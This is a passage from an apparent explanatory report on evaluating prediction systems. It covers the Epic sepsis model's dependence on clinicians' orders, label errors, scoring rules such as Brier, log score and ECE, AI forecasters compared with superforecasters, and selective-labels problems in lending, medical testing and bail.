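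The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to two choices in the model's development. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

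Kamran and colleagues examined the timing more closely, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. Doctors often act before a patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis, and in 84.8% of the sepsis cases they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Kamran and colleagues therefore tested the model with three cut-off times.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
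|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A doctor might suspect an infection and order antibiotics at 2 p.m. The model's score crosses the alert threshold at 3 p.m., and laboratory results at 4 p.m. show that the patient has met the criteria. With the second cut-off, the model predicted sepsis an hour early, but with the third it missed the case because the doctor had acted first. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so the doctor's order could have helped trigger the alert.

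The third cut-off is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to catch sepsis sooner. But the fall to 0.47 doesn't show how much the model relied on doctors' decisions, because the model also had less data at that point. The record contained a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the decline in Epic's model may reflect the difficulty of predicting earlier.

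The method may also have put both models at a disadvantage. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours and so had more time to reach a high score.

The result also depends on which orders count as a sign that the doctor has recognised sepsis. A doctor might order a lactate test just to rule sepsis out. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only the predictions made after antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, which is still poor but no longer worse than guessing.

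According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. A model with a low AUROC could still improve outcomes, since an alert might prompt staff to finish a treatment that a doctor has already ordered. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the model.

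The second version seems considerably better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four US health systems, though with many false alarms. Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test on this version. When they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. But this restriction may have removed few predictions, because their version of Sepsis-3 dates the start of sepsis from those same orders. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

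Even a prediction made before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis may come too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports that 153 clinicians, shown descriptions of eight real cases, would have started antibiotics on average 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At one alert threshold that Dutta and colleagues tested, the model's median warning came only 3.4 hours before the definition was met. The two figures come from different patients, and sepsis is easier to suspect in a written case description than on a busy ward. Still, a hospital that wants earlier treatment should compare the times of the model's alerts with the times its doctors would have acted anyway.

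### When the labels are wrong

Even with a good definition, some labels will be wrong. A laboratory may mix up two samples, or a doctor may misread a scan. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A perfect classifier would agree with the 900 correct labels and disagree with the 100 wrong ones, so its measured accuracy would be 90%.

For a question with two possible answers, let a be the system's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. If the system's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, then

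measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term covers cases in which the system and the label are both wrong and so agree. A system that is right 90% of the time will score 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, against labels that are 10% wrong. This is 8 points below the perfect classifier's score, although the true gap in accuracy is 10 points. Label errors therefore make good systems look worse and harder to tell apart.

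The distortion can be much larger when the condition is uncommon. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have a disease. With the same 10% error rate, 90 of them are correctly labeled as ill, but 90 of the 900 healthy patients are also labeled as ill. A perfect classifier flags the 100 patients who are really ill. Because only 90 of the 180 patients labeled as ill are among them, the classifier appears to miss half of all cases.

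If the errors are not independent, a system can score too high instead. If 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong and a system agrees with 970 labels, it must agree with at least 70 of the wrong ones. The most likely explanation is that the system learned from the same experts who wrote the labels and repeats their mistakes.

An evaluator can estimate the error rate by having someone recheck a random sample of labels, but the sample needs to be fairly large. Dutta and colleagues checked their sepsis labels against 35 patient records. Even if a check of that size found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 8%.

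### A later diagnosis as the label

Many illnesses have no single test that settles the diagnosis, so researchers often judge an early diagnosis by a later one. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues did this in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (*Science*, April 2026), which compared OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, with two experienced physicians on 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital.

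The model and the physicians worked only from the written record. They listed up to five possible diagnoses at each of three stages: when the patient arrived, after an emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

When patients arrived, o1's list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%. o1 led the better physician by nine patients on arrival but by only two at admission, where the difference was not statistically significant.

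According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), two internal medicine physicians from the research team decided the correct diagnosis for each patient. They independently read the patient's entire medical record, including notes from follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis. They then met to resolve disagreements. The same two physicians graded the lists.

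The reviewers read the whole record, which included much information that nobody had when the patient arrived. But the label is still an expert judgment based largely on what the treating doctors found and wrote down. If those doctors overlooked a disease and no later visit revealed it, the reviewers would probably have missed it too. A system that correctly suspected the disease would then have been marked down for it.

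The model also read the treating doctors' opinions. According to the earlier version, the record included the emergency doctor's reasoning at the second stage and the admitting doctor's assessment and plan at the third. The model could therefore do well at those stages by repeating a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, much as the sepsis model could respond to an order for antibiotics. The two physicians had the same notes, so the comparison with them was fair. But the 81.6% figure is weak evidence of how often o1 would reach the right diagnosis by itself. The result on arrival is better evidence, although even then the record included a nurse's presumptive diagnosis.

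The study also included only admitted patients. It therefore could not show whether o1 would have identified conditions that doctors missed in patients they sent home, for whom a missed diagnosis can be most dangerous.

Grading added further uncertainty. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. In another part of the study, two physicians used the same scale to grade the model's answers to published teaching cases, and they agreed 84% of the time. Lists for real patients are harder to grade because a patient may have several illnesses at once or leave hospital without a firm explanation.

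Brodeur and colleagues point out that decisions in an emergency department often concern how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them, and depend less on the exact diagnosis. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that a good list of possible diagnoses is not the same as better care. A future study could make the labels more reliable by naming in advance the test that would confirm each diagnosis, and by reporting separately on patients who never had that test.

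## Scoring predictions once outcomes are known

An evaluator needs to score predicted probabilities against the outcomes. Counting right and wrong answers discards too much, because it ignores how confident each prediction was. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the example of two models that assign the same event probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. Both predict that the event will happen, so they would get the same score, but a client deciding whether to risk a trial would treat the forecasts very differently.

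Researchers most often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. For n cases,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Predicting 50% every time scores 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out. Picking probabilities at random gives an expected score of about 0.33, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026).

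The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For an event given probability p, the score is ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. The score is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

### Why these scores reward honesty

Suppose a lawyer believes that a client has a 60% chance of winning, and her firm pays a bonus for low scores, where the score is the plain difference between the probability she states and the outcome. Her expected score would be 0.48 if she said 60% but 0.40 if she said 100%, so she would do best by overstating her confidence.

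Squaring the difference removes this incentive. If she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change q(1 − q), which reflects her own uncertainty about the case. Stating what she believes is the only way to reduce (p − q)² to zero. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The log score is also proper. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is q and reports p, her expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes.

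This guarantee applies to a forecaster who wants the best average score. Someone competing against hundreds of others for a single prize might still gain by exaggerating, because a few lucky extreme forecasts could be enough to win it.

The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for saying 90%. The corresponding log scores are −4.6 and −2.3, so the penalty is twice as large for the more confident mistake. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however many later predictions are right.

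### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose an adviser says 80% in 100 cases and the event occurs in 60 of them. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8², or 0.28. Saying 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25, and saying 60% would have scored 0.24. The difference between 0.28 and 0.24 is 0.04, the square of the adviser's 20-point calibration error.

Now suppose that the adviser also says 20% in another 100 cases, and the event occurs in 20 of those. Across all 200 cases, the base rate is 40%. An evaluator can split the overall Brier score into three parts:

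Brier score = calibration error − resolving power + uncertainty

calibration error = average of (p_k − f_k)²

resolving power = average of (f_k − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Here p_k is the probability the adviser stated in group k, f_k is the share of that group in which the event occurred, and f is the base rate. Larger groups count for more in the averages, in proportion to their size. Resolving power measures how well the adviser's forecasts separate cases with different chances. (Statisticians usually call it "resolution", a word that forecasters also use for deciding which outcome occurred.)

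The table compares this adviser with two others who see the same 200 cases.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolving power | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for one group and 20% for the other | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 60% for one group and 20% for the other | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 40% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The adviser who tells everyone 40% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish strong cases from weak ones (they have no resolution). The overconfident adviser has a better Brier score, and a client who knows this adviser's record can correct for the overconfidence by reading "80%" as 60%. No adjustment to the 40% forecast would show which cases are strong, because it is the same for every case.

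Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. If it occurs in half of all cases, an adviser who always states the base rate scores 0.25. If it occurs in 5%, the same method scores about 0.05. A raw Brier score of 0.05 can therefore reflect great skill or no skill, depending on how common the event is. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* addresses this by comparing each model with the base rate for similar questions. It uses 3,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price serves as a probability.

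A skill score is a common way to express this comparison. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the base-rate score. The overconfident adviser's skill score is 1 − 0.22/0.24, or about 8%. The adviser who says 60% and 20% gets about 17%.

### Expected calibration error

Many evaluations of AI systems report expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that occurred:

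ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average forecast in bin b − share that occurred in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b. ECE is easy to interpret, since a value of 0.07 means that forecasts were off by 7 percentage points on average. But the value depends on how the evaluator draws the bins.

Suppose an adviser gives an event a 60% chance in each of 100 cases, and it occurs in 80 of them. In another 100 cases the adviser says 90%, and the event occurs in 70. If all forecasts above 50% go in a single bin, the average forecast is 75%, the event occurs in 75% of cases, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the 60% and 90% forecasts go in separate bins, the adviser is wrong by 20 percentage points in each, and the ECE is 0.20. The lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty's study also had a small average error because larger errors in opposite directions offset each other.

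Very narrow bins can instead make a calibrated adviser look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated adviser says 80% and a bin has only 20 such cases, the share of those predictions that come true will differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points on average, by chance alone. With one case in every bin, the same adviser's expected calibration error (ECE) would average 0.32.

ECE is also not a proper scoring rule, because an adviser who always states the base rate gets a perfect score of zero. An evaluator should report ECE with a Brier or log score, along with the bins and the number of cases in each.

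### How many outcomes are needed

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an adviser's 80% forecasts are off by 5 points. The number of cases needed for 95% confidence limits of that width is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the stated probability, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate in a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, n is about 246. An adviser who makes 20 such forecasts a year would take 12 years to supply them.

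If the event really occurs 75% of the time, even 246 cases give only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference from 80%. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 530 cases, or 26 years. Large errors can be detected much sooner, since a margin of error of 20 points either way requires only 16 cases.

An AI system with thousands of users might make 246 such forecasts in a day, but it could take years to learn their outcomes. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and hundreds of claims decided by one court ruling are not independent.

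Comparing two good forecasters can also take many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, describes an AI system whose developers tested it against market prices on 64 live questions. The developers acknowledged that 64 were too few to tell the two apart statistically.

Measuring the rate of rare harms requires far more cases. If an adviser handles 246 cases without a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a serious harm, or 150 years at 20 cases a year. Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within half its value would take more than 15,000 cases.

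The Brier score is also insensitive to errors about rare events. Suppose a treatment seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, and one adviser states that risk correctly while another says 1 in 10,000. When a patient is harmed, their Brier scores for that case are almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.9998. The log score is more useful here because it separates the two advisers more clearly, at −6.9 and −9.2, though the evaluator still has to wait for enough harms to occur.

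### Errors that pooling hides

When evaluators combine different kinds of cases to get a large enough sample, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a law firm gives an 80% chance of success in each of 100 employment cases and wins 95, then gives the same chance in each of 100 property cases and wins 65. It won 160 of the 200 cases, so its 80% forecasts look perfect overall, even though they were 15 points too low for the employment clients and 15 points too high for the property clients.

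Real forecasts show a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that pooling questions from early and late in a prediction market's life can make the choice of questions look like forecasting ability. A system that makes its forecasts the day before markets close usually has an easier job than one that makes them a month earlier.

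### How AI forecasters compare with people

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were scoring about as well as the best human forecasters on short-term questions about public events. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench and Metaculus, which collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. This avoids the risk that the answer was already available to the model, a serious problem in tests on past events.

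The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The benchmark's market questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates its dataset questions from data series such as stock prices. The institute announced its latest results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

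Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds a tournament called FutureEval in which AI bots compete against professional forecasters, whom it selects for their record on the site. The results appear in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup, which Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* covered in September.

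| Test in 2026 | Questions | Horizon | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes/no questions from data series and prediction platforms | One week to ten years, but mostly short among those resolved | Superforecasters' forecasts from 2024, with an adjustment for difficulty | Several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters |
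| FutureEval, spring (Metaculus) | 63 yes/no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice | A few months at most | Team of 10 Pros on the same questions | Pros ahead of the bot team by 1.25 points, not significant |
| FutureEval, summer (Wilson) | Public events | A few months at most | Team of 10 Pros | Pros ahead by 0.26 points, not significant |
| Metaculus Cup, summer (Hindustan Times) | Public events | Resolved by September | Hundreds of entrants | AI systems first, second and fifth |

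Results on ForecastBench changed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, the leading system was from Cassi AI, and a test for a difference between it and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The institute therefore could not detect a difference, though a small one may exist.

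The human baseline in this comparison is also weak. The superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they answered many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but both conditions could plausibly have lowered the superforecasters' scores.

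A further problem with ForecastBench's market questions is that forecasters can see the market price. The benchmark's team found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line*, a forum post by Dominus (2026), compared entrants with the prices they had received. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. An AI system can therefore score well on these questions without adding any information beyond the market price.

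FutureEval is a better comparison in this respect, since the Pros and bots answered the same questions and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus scores the two teams with a version of the log score. When the answer to a yes/no question is yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The 95% interval for the spring result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better than the Pros or several points worse.

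The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In the second part of its analysis, Metaculus found that the bots did worse than the Pros on yes/no and multiple-choice questions and better on numeric ones, though it cautions that the samples are small. Its software also rejects the worst numeric forecasts, so bots avoid the penalty for them.

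The pros also had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. The bots' result is more impressive given how quickly they worked, but that speed doesn't matter to a client who cares only about accuracy.

Individual Pros kept more of an advantage. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot. By summer only four did, according to Wilson. The bots' success in the Metaculus Cup fits this trend, but the Cup had hundreds of entrants, so luck probably helped decide the top places.

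These results come mostly from specialised systems that combine several models with news searches. In spring, the best bot that Metaculus built with a simple standard prompt came 18th out of 173. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. A client who asks an ordinary chatbot for a probability may therefore get a worse forecast than a specialised system would give.

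Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on all 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

Trading profits are a poor substitute for these scores because they depend on the size and timing of bets as well as the accuracy of forecasts. A developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times, but the company did not reach the top five in the Metaculus Cup.

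### Public questions and a professional's cases

One question in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. An AI system could search for news, past deliveries and analysts' estimates. A lawyer forecasting an employment claim has a private file, a witness whose credibility matters, and no market price to consult, so good results on the Tesla question are only modest evidence that an AI system could forecast the claim well. They are more relevant to a financial adviser who needs an interest rate forecast, since ForecastBench includes questions of that kind.

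Horizons also differ, since most of the resolved questions cover only weeks or months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this point about the Metaculus tournaments. It also says that AI models have not matched superforecasters in the company's client work, though it notes that the sample is small.

Benchmark questions come with written rules for deciding the answer, and organisers discard many of the faulty ones. Metaculus, for example, annulled 30 of its 327 spring questions. A professional usually has to work out what to ask, and Good Judgment reports that AI models in its trials assumed data that did not exist and wrote ambiguous rules. ForecastBench also limits the form of the answer by using only yes/no questions, but a client considering a settlement needs to know how much a court might award as well as the chance of winning.

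That client also needs a conditional forecast, meaning a prediction of what will happen if she takes a particular course. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts it consulted in late 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

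In some professions, the better comparison is a statistical model built from past cases. A bank may have records of thousands of loans, and a hospital of thousands of admissions. In one study described by Xu and colleagues, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it, but a larger study found that the language model helped. Neither result shows whether a language model would predict defaults better than the bank's existing score.

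A law firm could get more relevant evidence by asking its lawyers and an AI system to predict the outcomes of the same open cases from the same files, then scoring both when the cases end. Using the same cases would remove differences in difficulty between the lawyers' cases and the AI's, but a firm that closes 20 cases a year would still need many years to detect a small difference in accuracy.

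## When outcomes are recorded only for some cases

A Brier score needs an outcome for every prediction, but many professional decisions prevent the outcome from occurring. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, and a doctor who decides against a biopsy gets no biopsy result. The recorded outcomes are called selective labels because they exist only for cases in which someone made a particular decision. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) lists the same problem in hiring, insurance, welfare services, tax audits and wildlife protection.

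The decision under review therefore determines which outcomes an evaluator can use. D'Amour explains that, with his small-loans data, he could easily check an AI system when it would have refused a loan that the officers had made, but not when it would have approved one they had refused. Lenders usually want an AI system to help them approve more good applicants, but they have no outcome data for the applicants they refused.

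### Why accuracy on the observed cases misleads

Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records of income, debts and payment history. A loan officer interviews them all and approves the 40 whose jobs seem secure. Four of the 40 (10%) default. If 24 of the 60 refused applicants would also have defaulted, the default rate for the whole group would have been 28%.

A model trained on the repayment data will predict a 10% default rate for applicants with this record. It will look well calibrated if the lender tests it on more applicants approved by the same officer. But 10% is the default rate among applicants the officer chose to approve, and the model can't identify them because nobody recorded what he learned in the interviews. If the lender replaces him with the model, it will approve all 100 applicants and have nearly three times as many defaults as it expected. Collecting more data on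 approved loans would only make the 10% estimate more precise.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the officer was prejudiced or a poor judge of job security, the refused applicants might have repaid at least as often as the approved ones.

If the officer had relied only on the recorded data, the lender could have compared refused applicants with approved ones who had similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that make exact estimates possible. Among people with the same record, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and people with every kind of record must have had some chance of approval. When the decision-maker may have seen more than the record contains, the paper gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

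### What a lender can learn about refused applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 60 of those 600 borrowers (10%) default. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants would be 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If all of them would have defaulted, it would be 460 in 1,000, or 46%. Without further information, the lender can't rule out any rate between these bounds.

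Bounds can be much narrower when the question is whether to replace the loan officers. If the system and the officers agree about an applicant, they make the same mistake or none. If the system is stricter, the repayment record shows who was right. The only uncertainty comes from people whom the officers refused and the system would approve. D'Amour shows that the difference in the cost of mistakes then lies within a range of width

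(1 + c) × share of applicants refused by the officers but approved by the system

Here c is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, as a fraction of the cost of a default. For each of these applicants, the system's approval costs 1 if the applicant would have defaulted, and the officers' refusal costs c if the applicant would have repaid. Suppose the system would approve 50 of the 400 refused applicants and c is 0.2. The width is then 1.2 × 0.05, or 0.06, which is the cost of 60 defaults per 1,000 applicants. The width would be eight times as large if the system would approve all 400.

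The lender can learn more by approving a few of the refused applicants at random. Suppose it picks 20 of the 400 by lottery, and six of them default. That suggests a default rate of about 30% among refused applicants, or 120 of the 400. Adding the 60 known defaults gives 180 in 1,000, so the estimate for all applicants is 18%. The approximate 95% margin of error is

0.4 × 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.08

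The factor of 0.4 is the share of applicants whom the lender refused. The range narrows from 6% to 46% down to about 10% to 26%. If each loan was for $5,000 and the lender recovered nothing from the six defaulters, the experiment cost $30,000, less the interest paid by the other 14 borrowers. Halving the margin of error to 4 points would require about 80 random approvals and cost roughly four times as much.

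To avoid this expense, many lenders instead estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, which they call reject inference. In the simplest version, the lender trains a model on its approved loans and applies it to the refused applicants. If the model predicts that 20% of them would have defaulted, the estimated default rate for all applicants is 14%. A lender that suspects its officers of using unrecorded information might multiply the refused applicants' predicted risk by 1.5, which raises the estimate to 18%, or by 2, which raises it to 22%. The data on approved loans are equally consistent with all three estimates, so the result depends on the multiplier the lender chooses.

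Some lenders look up whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. This provides real evidence, but only about applicants whom another lender approved, perhaps on different terms. Crook and Banasik (2004, cited in Balachandar and colleagues) asked in their title whether reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid, really improves credit scoring models. It can do so reliably only if it adds new data or a justified assumption about refused applicants.

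### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they measure the accuracy of a test, because doctors usually order the reference standard, such as a biopsy, only for patients who seem likely to be ill. This selection causes an error called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns AI systems that read heart tracings, cites Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on the problem.

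Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A test flags 80 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, is 80%. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients, so its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 90%. Doctors biopsy every patient with a positive result but only a tenth of those with a negative one.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
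| Positive test | 80 | 90 | 170 | 170 (80 ill, 90 healthy) |
| Negative test | 20 | 810 | 830 | 83 (2 ill, 81 healthy) |

An evaluator who counts only the biopsied patients will find that 82 were ill and that the test caught 80 of them, a sensitivity of 98%. Of the 171 healthy patients who had a biopsy, the test cleared 81, a specificity of 47%. These figures wrongly suggest that the test misses almost nobody who is ill and raises far too many false alarms.

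The standard correction, named after Begg and Greenes, uses the biopsied patients to estimate how many of the unbiopsied patients had the disease. Two of the 83 biopsied patients with negative results had it. Applying that share to all 830 patients with negative results gives 20 missed cases, which brings the estimated sensitivity back to 80%. This estimate is fragile because it rests on two patients. Allowing for chance, the true sensitivity could be from about 53% to 97%.

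The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same test result, doctors did not choose the sicker ones for a biopsy. Suppose they did, and 10 of the 83 were ill. The correction would then imply 100 missed cases instead of 20, and a sensitivity of 44%. Applying it mechanically would make the test look much worse than it is, although ignoring verification bias would still make the test look too good.

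AI systems are vulnerable to the same error. A doctor deciding whether to investigate a possible heart attack may see the same heart tracing as the AI system, but also hears the patient describe the pain. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Corbin and colleagues (2023) found that testing a model only on patients with recorded outcomes can substantially distort estimates of its performance across all the patients it is meant for.

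### Comparing a model with strict and lenient judges

An evaluator can sometimes fill in part of the missing data because some decision-makers are more lenient than others. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) developed a method called contraction that uses these differences, and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a model with the stricter of two judges, who each decide 1,000 bail cases. The strict judge releases 700 defendants, and 120 of them miss a court date or are rearrested. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them do.

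1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The outcome is on record for all of them.
2. Use the model to rank the 900 from highest to lowest risk, without looking at the outcomes.
3. Remove the 200 whom the model ranks as riskiest. This leaves 700 releases out of 1,000 cases, the same rate as the strict judge's.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 700 and divide by all 1,000 cases.

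If 90 of the 200 removed defendants had failed, 90 failures remain. The evaluator can then compare the model's failure rate of 9% with the strict judge's 12% at the same release rate, without guessing what any detained defendant would have done.

The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases at random, or nearly so. If the lenient judge usually handled minor offences, her defendants would have been less risky, and the evaluator would wrongly credit the model for their lower risk. The evaluator must also assume that a released defendant behaves the same way whichever judge released him. That assumption could fail if one judge sets stricter conditions or sends more reminders about court dates.

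Even with random assignment, contraction can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%. It also doesn't test the model entirely on its own, because the 100 defendants she detained stay detained even if the model would have released some of them, and nobody knows what they would have done. She may have detained them because of something she saw in the courtroom, in which case the model benefits from her judgment.

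Chance matters too, especially if the lenient judge has decided few cases. With 1,000 cases for each judge, the 95% margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 2.7 points. With 200 cases each, it would be about 6 points, too large for the evaluator to tell which was better.

D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses more of the data. They consider a randomised trial in which some human decision-makers have AI assistance and others do not. Each group's decisions provide outcomes for some people whom the other group might have detained or refused. Combining the groups gives tighter bounds on how well an AI system would perform alone than comparing it only with the most lenient group.

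### What the bail studies found

Kleinberg and his colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with judges by using the nearly random assignment of bail cases. In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

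These are large effects, but the simulation needed more assumptions than contraction does. An algorithm that jails the same number of people but chooses them differently must release some defendants whom judges detained, and their outcomes are missing. Contraction only adds detentions, so it gives firmer evidence about a stricter policy than about one that releases some detained defendants and jails others in their place.

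The judges may also have had other aims, such as reducing racial inequity or preventing violent crime more than missed court dates. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) reports that New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. A judge who released someone likely to be rearrested but certain to come to court was following the law, although the release would count as a mistake if decisions were scored on rearrests.

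Different aims probably can't explain all of the judges' decisions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes the economist Ashesh Rambachan's study of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. He found that the decisions of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with expected utility maximisation. Roughly speaking, those judges' choices don't fit any consistent weighing of the harm of wrongly releasing people against the harm of wrongly detaining them.

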